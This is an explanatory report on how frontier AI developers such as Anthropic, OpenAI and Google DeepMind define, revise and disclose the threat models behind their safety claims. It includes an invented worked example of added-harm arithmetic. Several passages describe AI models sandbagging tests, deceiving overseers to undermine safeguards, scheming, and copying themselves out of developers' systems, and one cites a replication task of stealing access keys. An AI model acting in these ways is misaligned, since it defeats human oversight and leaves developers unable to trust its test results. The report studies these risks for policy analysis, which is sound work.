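# How AI developers define and revise the threat models behind their safety claims, and what they must disclose

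## What a threat model is and how a safety claim depends on it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers test them for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, including helping with biological weapons, attacking critical computer systems and acting outside human control. Since 2023 many developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which severe risks the company assesses and how it responds to them. They usually also publish a system card with a new model, which reports the tests and the company's conclusions about safety. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research organisation METR, lists twelve companies with a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

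A safety claim is a developer's published statement that a model lacks a dangerous capability, or that its safeguards keep a risk acceptable. No such claim covers every attacker and every kind of harm. Each claim depends on a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm, with which resources, by which route, in which setting and on what scale. The developer writes the threat model and can revise it, after which a claim such as "this model does not pose a significant risk" may mean something different even if its wording stays the same. Developers can have good reasons to revise, such as correcting an error or adding a danger that nobody had considered, but a revision can also make a claim easier to meet.

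### Two kinds of safety claim

A developer making an inability claim states that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, or cannot do it well enough to matter. With a safeguards claim, the developer accepts that the model has or might have the capability, and states that refusals, monitoring, access limits and similar measures keep the risk acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google and OpenAI, pairs each claim with a threshold in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). An "enabling capability threshold" is the point at which a model could enable extreme harm if the developer released it without further safeguards. Once a model has crossed it, an "acceptable development or deployment threshold" determines whether the safeguards are good enough for training or release to go ahead.

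Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains a claim of each kind. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic found it hard to tell with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use them. It therefore treated the model as if it could, and claimed that filters, access controls, protection against theft and other measures make the catastrophic risk "low but still not negligible". For novel weapons, Anthropic claimed that the model had not crossed the threshold. The first claim depends on how well safeguards such as the filters resist attack, while the second depends on the capability tests.

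Developers also publish claims that a model has a capability, as well as claims that it lacks one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) states that the company's model Astra can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

### The parts of a threat model

Threat modelling came to AI from cybersecurity and national security. Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as the release of a pathogen, and ask where an AI model would help. They can also start with a model's abilities and ask what someone might do with them. The Frontier Model Forum considers a combination most effective. Before doing either, a developer chooses which hazards, or possible sources of harm, to assess, and it makes no safety claim about those it leaves out. The Forum's report favours hazards where the model adds risk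 beyond existing tools, the harm would be severe, a credible path leads to it, and events could move too fast to reverse.

For each chosen hazard the threat model has six parts: actor, resources, route, harm, setting and baseline.

Developers' descriptions of the actor vary widely. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected every description of an attacker from the frameworks of twelve developers as they stood on 21 April 2026. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Others used labels such as "well-resourced" and gave no figures. The coding start-up Magic specified a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Zhang objects that evaluators need such details to decide whether to give a model five tries at a test problem or a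 hundred, because the right number depends on how much time and money the attacker has. Zhang proposes that developers specify six attributes before they test: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The last four are what this report calls resources.

The actor may also be the model itself. In a risk report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. That argument covered only harm caused largely by the model's own actions, and excluded threat models in which people deliberately do harm. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that the model gives limited help to would-be weapon makers who otherwise lack the ability, so the judgement does not cover a trained weapons chemist.

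The route is the chain of steps from the model to the harm. For biological weapons, an attacker needs a laboratory and dangerous materials as well as knowledge, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) points out. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks cyber risk into scenarios, each with an actor, a target and a method of attack. They range from phishing by the least capable attackers to espionage by the most capable, who use malware that changes its form to avoid detection. Few frameworks publish this much detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks for publishing its list of threat scenarios. To score higher, the developer would also have had to publish the causal pathways, with sensitive details removed, and the scenarios it had considered and set aside.

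Developers have no common measure of harm. The Forum's taxonomy report puts the usual range at severe harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, defines "severe harm" in a footnote. An attack that kills twenty people can fall outside such definitions.

A safety claim also depends on the model's setting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research in sealed-off computing environments, use by employees, and release to the public, with different protections at each stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts risks from developing and storing a model as well as from using it. A claim about a hosted service does not carry over to a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) anyone can download. Zhang notes that anyone with the weights can switch off filters outside the model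 and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

The baseline is what the attacker could do without the model. Much of the argument over safety claims depends on it.

### Thresholds, uplift and the choice of baseline

A capability threshold describes a level of ability at which a developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. It summarizes a threat model in a sentence. The Frontier Model Forum compared capability thresholds with three alternatives: a limit on the computing power used in training, a threat scenario that the model must not enable, and a numerical limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. The numerical limit measures risk most directly but is the hardest to apply. Developers have mostly settled on capability thresholds as a compromise.

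The Forum found that its members' frameworks shared a core threshold for biological weapons: whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. This threshold specifies an actor, part of a route and a baseline. It doesn't define "significantly", and the Forum conceded that developers must use their own judgement about what the word means. The Forum also found that members fully agreed only on the importance of low-skilled attackers, although several had thresholds for experts too.

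Whether a model "significantly enables" a harmful act depends on uplift, which is how much more likely or easier the act becomes with the model than at the baseline. Researchers measure uplift by comparing a group that has access to a model with one that doesn't. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, in which novices with several frontier models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with internet search alone. This result applies to novices doing knowledge tasks, compared with internet search, and doesn't measure anyone's chance of making a weapon.

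"Reference class" can mean either the group that a claim generalises over (novices, in this trial) or the baseline that it compares against (internet search). A developer can revise one without changing the other.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what other available tools and models already pose. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) turned this idea into a procedure for models with downloadable weights. The analyst names a threat, establishes how large it is without such models, lists existing defences, and then looks for evidence of added risk. A study that skips any of these steps may still be sound, but on its own it does not show that the models increased the risk.

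Developers choose which tools count as "already available". In May 2025, OpenAI's threshold for known biological threats compared a model with the tools of 2021, Anthropic's with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon's with whatever research and tools were public at the time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses a baseline in which attackers gain nothing from AI. The Forum's two reports give arguments for and against each approach. A fixed year prevents models from looking harmless merely because other tools have improved. But it ignores real changes in the world, and it may handicap a careful developer whose competitors have no such restraint. A moving baseline avoids both problems but allows "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk, each tolerable alone, add up.

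### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The method comes from industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car making, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) argues that frontier AI work should draw more on what those industries learned. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches what a safety case might look like for a current model. The top-level claim is that the system poses no unacceptable risk, and under it are several capability limits, each with evidence that the model stays below it.

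*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the usual steps of such an inability argument. A red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, works out how someone could cause a catastrophe with the model. It then designs substitute tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real strategies. The testers train the model further to bring out whatever ability it has, and the model still fails the tasks. The argument also assumes that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the attackers it represents. Whether that is true depends on which attackers the threat model covers, because a team that can match an amateur may not match a state laboratory.

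*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes the other kind of argument, for a hypothetical AI assistant that does have a dangerous capability. Most of the case concerns the safeguards, including whether the test requests resemble real ones, whether the red team is competent and well paid, and whether the developer can fix a failure within a month. But the case also rests on a claim, near the top of the argument, that the assistant can raise the risk above the limit only by helping novices along one particular pathway. The paper supports this claim with expert assessment of capability tests. If the claim is false, the conclusion can still fail even if the safeguards perform as measured against novices, because the danger may come from someone else.

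*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends that developers start by stating what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what else they are assuming.

### A formula for added harm, with an invented example

The dependence of a claim on its threat model is easiest to see in arithmetic. Added harm, counted in expected successful attacks over some period, is

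added harm = sum over groups of (people × share who attempt × rise in success rate over the baseline)

Multiplying each group's term by the damage of a typical attack would turn attacks into deaths or dollars.

Clymer and colleagues use a more detailed version for a single group. Their risk estimate is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D the damage per success, p(t) the chance of success for an attacker who invests time t, and f(t) the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to invest. The uplift is this risk with the safeguarded model minus the same risk without any model. Safeguards enter through time. If getting forbidden answers past the filters costs an attacker weeks, the same chance of success arrives weeks later, and fewer attackers will persist that long. The group consists of novices with little or no relevant experience and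 less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks.

Both formulas hold the number of attempts fixed, so if a model led more people to try, the total would leave out the harm from those extra attempts.

The numbers in this example are invented. Group A consists of 10,000 novices, of whom 0.1% attempt an attack, which makes 10 attempts. The model raises their success rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, so it adds 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 expected successful attacks. Group B consists of 200 skilled teams, of whom 1% attempt an attack, which makes 2 attempts. The model raises their success rate from 5% to 10%, so it adds 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. If the developer instead compares the model with rival models that already raise Group B's success rate to 9%, the increase for Group B falls to 2 × 0.01 = 0.02.

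| What the claim covers (invented figures) | Added by Group A | Added by Group B | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices only | 0.01 | left out | 0.01 |
| Novices and skilled teams, B's baseline at 5% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Novices and skilled teams, B's baseline at 9% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

In every row, the model is the same and skilled teams who use it succeed 10% of the time. Yet a developer with a limit of 0.05 would pass on the first row, fail on the second and pass again on the third.

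The model doubles the success rate in both groups, yet Group B accounts for ten times as much added harm, so readers learn little from a headline such as "doubles the chance of success" unless they also know the starting rate and the number of attempts. Both baselines for Group B are valid. The 9% baseline is the success rate if this developer withheld its model while its rivals kept theirs on sale, and the 5% baseline is the rate with the tools that teams had before the rival models. Risk creep appears as soon as the two baselines differ. If five developers in turn each raise the teams' success rate by one percentage point, taking it from 5% to 10%, each can truthfully report an addition of 0.02, although together they have added 0.10.

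### How a revision changes a claim

Widening is a revision that makes a safety claim cover more actors, harms, routes or settings, such as adding skilled teams to a claim about novices. Listing a new hazard does not necessarily widen a claim. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced "Research Categories" for areas that might pose severe risks but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Until such an area has a threshold, there is no safety claim for it to widen.

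A safety claim covers less when its threat model is narrowed, for example by dropping the skilled teams or by raising the baseline from 5% to 9%. Raising the baseline leaves every actor on the list, but the harm between those two figures is no longer counted.

A clarifying revision states more exactly what the text already meant. A developer may be clarifying its claim when it attaches a sum of money to "well-resourced", but if the sum excludes groups that the old phrase covered, the revision narrows the claim. When the old phrase was vague, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the developer has clarified the claim or narrowed it.

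A developer can also move a hazard out of its framework and address it elsewhere. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and left it to its usage rules, its guidelines for model behaviour and its investigations of misuse. After such a move, claims made under the framework no longer cover the hazard. How much protection is lost depends on whether the other measures include a test, a threshold and a consequence for crossing it.

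Raising a capability threshold weakens the claim that a model has not reached it, though it can look like a change to the developer's plans alone. Suppose the developer in the invented example defines its threshold as a success rate for skilled teams. With the threshold at 8%, "not reached" means that the rate is below 8%, so the teams' contribution, measured against the 5% baseline, is below 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 expected attacks. If the developer raises the threshold to 15%, "not reached" means only that the contribution is below 2 × 0.10 = 0.20. The model's rate is 10%, so it had reached the old threshold but has not reached the new one. The increase has the opposite effect on the claim that a model has reached its threshold, which becomes stronger.

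Real thresholds are mostly stated in words rather than numbers, so readers have to judge from the wording whether a threshold has become stricter or looser. A changelog summarises the changes between versions, but it includes only what its author chose to describe. A redline is a copy that marks every changed word, so readers can judge the changes for themselves.

### Two responses to a challenge

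Suppose a developer claims that its model gives attackers no meaningful help, and a critic shows that the model raises skilled teams' chance of success by five percentage points. The developer can add skilled teams to the threat model, report 0.11 instead of 0.01, and then either withdraw the claim or defend it with new evidence about safeguards. Or it can change a definition so that the published claim stays true and the critic's finding no longer counts against it. For example, it might say that "attackers" meant novices all along, or that help is "meaningful" only if it more than doubles the chance of success.

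People who claim that a model is dangerous can do the same. A researcher might warn that the model makes skilled teams far more capable, then learn that rival models already bring them to 9%. She could accept that the model adds one point, or reply that she always meant a comparison with a world without AI, in which case it adds five. Vague conditions also make a claim hard to refute. If outside testers failed to reproduce the abilities that OpenAI attributes to Astra "with the right tools and access", a defender of the designation could answer that the testers had used the wrong tools.

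Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two responses apart because both end in a new definition, but the order of events helps. Zhang compares specifying attackers in advance to the plans that medical researchers file before a trial, which make it harder to choose a favourable measure once the results are in. But a definition fixed in advance can be wrong, and a developer that kept defining attackers as novices after learning about the skilled teams would be consistent but misleading. A developer with good reason to change a definition late can still publish the result under both versions. In the invented example, it would publish both 0.11 and 0.03.

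## 2023 and 2024: the first company frameworks and the first rewrite

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with a "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. The companies were mostly describing dangers from models they had not built yet. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described risks that might "eventually" go beyond those of present-day models, and Anthropic compared its task to building an airplane while flying it. All three companies therefore expected to revise what they had written.

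### What the first versions covered

Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would need stronger protection against theft and misuse, and Anthropic promised to pause training if that protection wasn't ready.

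A model could reach ASL-3 by substantially raising the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe, compared with a baseline of what search engines and textbooks already made possible. Anthropic expected non-state attackers, such as terrorists and hacker groups, to benefit first. Higher levels covered states and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, so a rival's dangerous model could not be used to justify a dangerous Claude model. The baseline could still change, and a model could drop back to ASL-2 if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find.

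A model could also reach ASL-3 by showing early signs of autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself and gather resources without human help. To meet this threshold, it had to pass at least half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One success in ten tries counted as passing a task. Anthropic listed five tasks, including building a fake version of its own service to steal access keys and adding a feature to a web programming toolkit. It called the five tasks placeholders and expected them to change substantially.

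OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI graded each risk from low to critical. It would release a model only if every grade was medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing it only if every grade was high or lower. The CBRN grades depended partly on which attackers the model could help. "Medium" meant it could meaningfully help existing experts create a known threat. "High" included help for anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, and "critical" included help for anyone.

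OpenAI rated persuasion by comparing the model with human writers and speakers. A model rated "low" was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and one rated "critical" could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Neither of the other companies had a persuasion category, and OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025. OpenAI also planned to keep searching for "unknown unknowns" because it considered its list of categories almost certainly incomplete.

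To set the "Critical Capability Levels" in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind identified the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then worked out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique from that time, counts seven such levels across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* notes that the company covered only biology, whereas OpenAI covered all CBRN threats, and considers the omitted hazards lower priorities that still need checking.

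| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm to many people | "Severe" harm |
| Attackers (biological weapons) | Non-state attackers, with about ten exceptions | Experts, people with basic training, or anyone, depending on the grade | Non-experts for known threats, experts for novel ones |
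| Baseline (biological weapons) | Search engines and textbooks, excluding other advanced AI | Existing resources, such as textbooks and search engines | "Other means" |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind attached no date to these baselines and did not exclude rival AI models from them, so both were moving baselines.

The August 2024 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of the three frameworks, identifies four threat models they shared: biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research. The companies did not always define these the same way. Google DeepMind defined its autonomy risk as the misuse of models that can act independently, while Anthropic thought such models could be dangerous even if nobody meant to misuse them.

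### How the companies planned to change their frameworks

Anthropic required its board to approve any change to its framework after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body with a role in the company's governance. The company had to publish the change before it took effect. If a model triggered a test that Anthropic then judged too cautious, the company could write a new test, but it had to update the public document before it resumed training. It could substantially loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state risking catastrophe by rushing AI development, but promised to consult governments first.

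At OpenAI, any team could propose a change, but had to include the new wording and the evidence for and against it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the proposal, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could overrule the decision. OpenAI planned to show the record to its board and, with redactions, to its staff. An outsider comparing two published versions would not necessarily have seen the evidence against a change. The beta was still in use in February 2025, when OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) cited its limit on further development.

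Google DeepMind presented its framework as a first version with an initial set of capability levels. It also committed to less. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an annotated copy of the announcement, points out that the company described possible safeguards but gave no plan for what it would do when a model triggered its tests.

### What the Seoul commitments asked for

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI developers. The commitments were voluntary. As *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* sets out, each company undertook to publish a safety framework and to:

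- assess the risks of its models across their life cycle, including before release;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards;
- explain how it would choose safeguards and put them in place;
- set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below the thresholds.

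The companies had to define what they considered intolerable, but each could choose its own attackers, harms and baselines, so two companies could keep the same promise with thresholds that nobody could compare.

### Anthropic's first rewrite

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. It was the first of two complete rewrites, and the second came in February 2026. A changelog at the end gives reasons for most of the major changes. Overall, the company wanted a "more flexible and nuanced approach".

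*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique posted online soon afterwards, compares the old and new wording, and Anthropic employees replied to it. It also cites the risk-management group SaferAI, which said the new policy was weaker and vaguer than the old one. The critic agreed that it was vaguer but argued that the old thresholds had never been very precise, apart from the 50% score for autonomy.

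#### Autonomous replication and automated AI research

Under version 1.0, a model that passed half of the autonomy tasks needed ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 instead set a checkpoint at a similar level of ability, which a model reaches when it can complete a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. At the checkpoint, Anthropic must test for more advanced abilities and specify the safeguards for them. It also aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by then. The change narrowed Anthropic's safety claim, because a model said to need only ASL-2 safeguards may now have this level of autonomy.

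Anthropic explained that it had set the original trigger so that some threshold would be in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer thought such abilities required ASL-3 safeguards. The 2023 text gives this explanation some support, because Anthropic had already written there that an ASL-3 model was unlikely to survive on its own in the real world and that the main danger was someone stealing and misusing it.

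*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that, apart from a brief mention of replication, the new policy does not address models that copy themselves out of the company's systems or scheme against their developers. The old policy required "containment", which covered escape as well as theft, while the new one requires only "security". The critique concedes that the containment requirement had done little about escape at ASL-3.

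Anthropic also widened the policy by adding a threshold for automated AI research. In 2023 it had only guessed that this ability might belong at ASL-4. Now a model would cross the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it dramatically sped up AI progress. Such a model would need at least ASL-3 security, and Anthropic expected to need more. Anthropic reasoned that the model could make AI advance faster than anyone could assess the risks.

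Anthropic defined "dramatically" as two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to early 2024, in a single year. It measured progress in effective compute, which converts better methods into the extra computing power that would produce the same gain. Over that period, the effective compute of the leading models grew about 35-fold a year, the product of 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after training. The threshold was therefore 35² ≈ 1,000-fold growth in one year.

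The critic pointed out that this takes more than a doubling of research speed. If computing power still grows 4.2-fold a year, the other improvements must supply about 1,225 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 292-fold instead of 2.8 × 3 = 8.4-fold. Because the gains multiply, their rates are compared using logarithms (ln 292 ÷ ln 8.4 ≈ 2.7), so those improvements would have to come about 2.7 times as fast. A company that waited to observe a 1,000-fold year would also be late, since progress would be even faster by the time it had measured one. On the critic's reading, Anthropic had replaced its old autonomy trigger with a much higher one.

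#### From a test score to an argument

In version 1.0, a set score on a test triggered the response. In version 2.0, Anthropic has to argue that a model is far enough below each threshold, and if the argument fails, it must act as though the model has crossed that threshold. The argument has to cover the most likely and most serious threat models and show that no unexamined one carries substantial risk. Five tasks could never show that much, so the company must now consider more. But outsiders no longer have a fixed score to check the decision against.

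Anthropic's reasons were that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepts some of this flexibility but objects that the decision now rests with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, and it calls for outside auditors. An Anthropic employee replied that no outside body could yet do the job. A commenter from METR said that would be a misleading conclusion, because the companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger constraint than METR's capacity.

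Anthropic had changed its autonomy tests before it changed the policy. In an October 2024 entry on its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) admitted replacing the placeholder tasks in its latest evaluations, although the old policy "could be interpreted as also requiring a policy update". It believed the new tests were stronger. The same entry lists three other shortfalls: Anthropic had finished a round of tests three days late, had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed the tests in one domain to provide the promised safety margin. It judged that all four posed minimal risk.

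The critic at first denied any ambiguity, arguing that a 50% score on the listed tasks was the threshold and that Anthropic had wrongly treated it as only an early warning in its report on Claude 3 Opus. The critic withdrew the charge after another commenter argued that the threshold was half of all tasks of that kind, and that the five listed tasks were examples.

The old text supports both readings. Anthropic had defined the trigger by "the tasks listed" in an appendix, and had given small changes to its evaluations as an example of a policy update. But in the appendix it called the tasks placeholders. Anthropic later complained about having to get board approval for tests, which fits the stricter reading better.

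The five tasks were a poor measure in any case. If success on each task is independent of the others, a model able to pass exactly half of all such tasks would have an even chance of passing two or fewer of the five, and so of appearing to be below the threshold. The critic accepted that Claude 3 Opus had not crossed the threshold, so the dispute is about whether Anthropic followed its own procedure.

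#### Attackers and copied models

Anthropic described its new list of attackers for ASL-3 security as a clarification. Most of the list did clarify the earlier term "non-state attackers", including hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees. But Anthropic also included state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, which the earlier term did not cover.

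In 2023 Anthropic promised to make theft of an ASL-3 model impossible for advanced attackers "without significant expense". In 2024 it excluded state programmes that specifically target the company and highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would add little to what such attackers could already do. This reasoning addresses harm by the attackers themselves, but not harm by a less capable group that receives the stolen model from a state.

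In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, one commenter said the new wording was more specific about whom the company must defend against. The critic did not think the security standard had become weaker, but found both versions vague. Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to publish a fuller list of its security measures after a report from the research organisation RAND. The report came out in May 2024, but the critic said the list never appeared.

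Under the same changelog heading, "Clarified", Anthropic recorded that it had removed the 2023 policy's ASL-2 requirement to monitor for large-scale distillation attempts. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which lets an attacker copy some of its abilities without stealing its weights. Anthropic dropped the requirement because models under ASL-2 safeguards had not reached dangerous thresholds. The ASL-2 safeguards therefore cover fewer routes of attack, and the reason for the change depends on the capability tests being accurate, because if a model has a dangerous ability that the tests missed, a copy may have it too.

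#### Changes without a changelog entry

Anthropic promised in version 2.0 to record "any differences" between versions in a changelog. The changelog for version 2.0 covers only "the most notable changes" and omits at least three substantial ones.

Cyberattacks had counted towards the misuse trigger in 2023, although Anthropic had not yet published tests for them. In 2024 Anthropic narrowed the trigger by moving them to a list of abilities that needed further study, without a threshold, so a model's cyber abilities alone no longer triggered ASL-3. It thought stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because the same abilities could help defenders. Anthropic also considered persuasion, but did not think it was understood well enough to include.

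Anthropic changed both the attacker and the baseline in its threshold for CBRN weapons. The threshold now compared what people with a basic scientific or technical background, funding and up to a year could do with a model's help to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. Fixing the baseline at 2023 makes it clearer. The new definition of the attacker may be narrower than "non-state attackers", and *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* suggests that the threshold might now leave out moderately sophisticated groups.

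Anthropic also replaced the 2023 emergency clause with a footnote that allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The reasoning was that its own models would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic had rejected similar reasoning in 2023, when it excluded rivals' models from its baseline. If it used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. The critic accepted the idea behind the exception but wanted the company to be more explicit about the danger, for instance by publishing how many deaths a year it expected to cause.

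## 2025: categories dropped, attackers excluded and hazards added

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all revised their frameworks in 2025, as they came closer to needing stronger safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm, although its tests had not yet found such a system. In May, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, eight days after changing which threats they had to withstand.

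### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, shortly before it released its model o3. These were its first changes to the framework since December 2023, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* notes. OpenAI now fully tracks a hazard only if the risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on a framework from Meta:

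- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** the same attacker could not cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021.
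- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it.

Hazards that meet all five criteria become Tracked Categories, which have thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI can put others in Research Categories, for which it promises to develop threat models and tests and to publish summaries "where feasible".

The first criterion excludes any danger that nobody has described yet. OpenAI's 2023 sample scorecard had a row for "unknown unknowns", but version 2 has no equivalent. The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI will now revise the framework only after an unknown danger becomes known, even though the purpose of the old category was to take such dangers seriously beforehand. But the old row had little practical value, since the sample scorecard rated it "low" without listing any tests.

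| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, all tracked | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological in a Research Category |
| Persuasion | Tracked, with four grades | Outside the framework |
| Self-replication | "Critical" if a model can "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction | Research Category without a threshold |
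| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Release | "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" | High models need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Specially trained test models | Tests on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" | "doing finetuning if the weights will be released" |
| A rival's unsafe release | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, on three conditions |

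OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons because it could not fully study them without classified information and a nuclear weapon requires materials and equipment that are very hard to get. The blogger accepted the change as a sensible way to prioritise.

### Self-replication and concealed abilities

Axios reported that OpenAI was adding categories for models that could replicate themselves or conceal their abilities. In 2023, self-replication was already one of the abilities that made a model "critical" for autonomy, and OpenAI would not develop such a model further unless safeguards lowered the risk. Version 2 split the old autonomy category in three. AI self-improvement stayed a Tracked Category. Self-replication and "long-range autonomy" (carrying out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction) became Research Categories because OpenAI considered their threat models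 too immature for full tracking. thezvi disagreed, citing a newly published benchmark, RepliBench, as evidence that models were close to replicating themselves.

Under version 2, a claim that a model is below every threshold is therefore narrower, because it no longer covers self-replication. If the danger grows, OpenAI plans to make self-replication a Tracked Category again.

Two new Research Categories cover concealment, which was a more genuine addition. One covers sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and the other covers attempts to undermine safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that oversee the model. If OpenAI finds sandbagging that it cannot overcome, it may use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability instead of the test score. Accounting for sandbagging strengthens claims about other hazards, because a low score on a weapons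 test is weak evidence of safety if the model was hiding what it could do.

OpenAI also widened the framework to cover its own use of its models. A model with High cyber abilities needs safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) before large-scale use inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review posted online, calls this much better than the 2023 text but criticizes the fact that only the cybersecurity category triggers these safeguards.

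### Thresholds that moved in both directions

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI fixed the baseline at the tools available in 2021, which strengthens a claim that a model is below the threshold. But it removed part of the definition of "High". In 2023, a model reached that level if it helped a novice make a known weapon or helped an expert develop a novel one. OpenAI included novel threats because it saw even a weak one as an early sign of catastrophic ones. In version 2, help for experts counts only at the Critical level, and only if the novel threat is "highly dangerous". A model that helps experts create weaker novel threats can now be below both the High and Critical thresholds. The changelog doesn't mention this. Even so, thezvi judged the weapons thresholds stronger overall and better defined.

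The Critical threshold for cybersecurity became easier to reach. A model could meet the 2023 version by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects", but now it needs to do so only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's 2026 statement that Astra can attack many well-protected systems matches the newer wording but would not have met the earlier requirement of "all". OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. In August 2026, however, it was still rewriting the framework after finding that Astra might have reached that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

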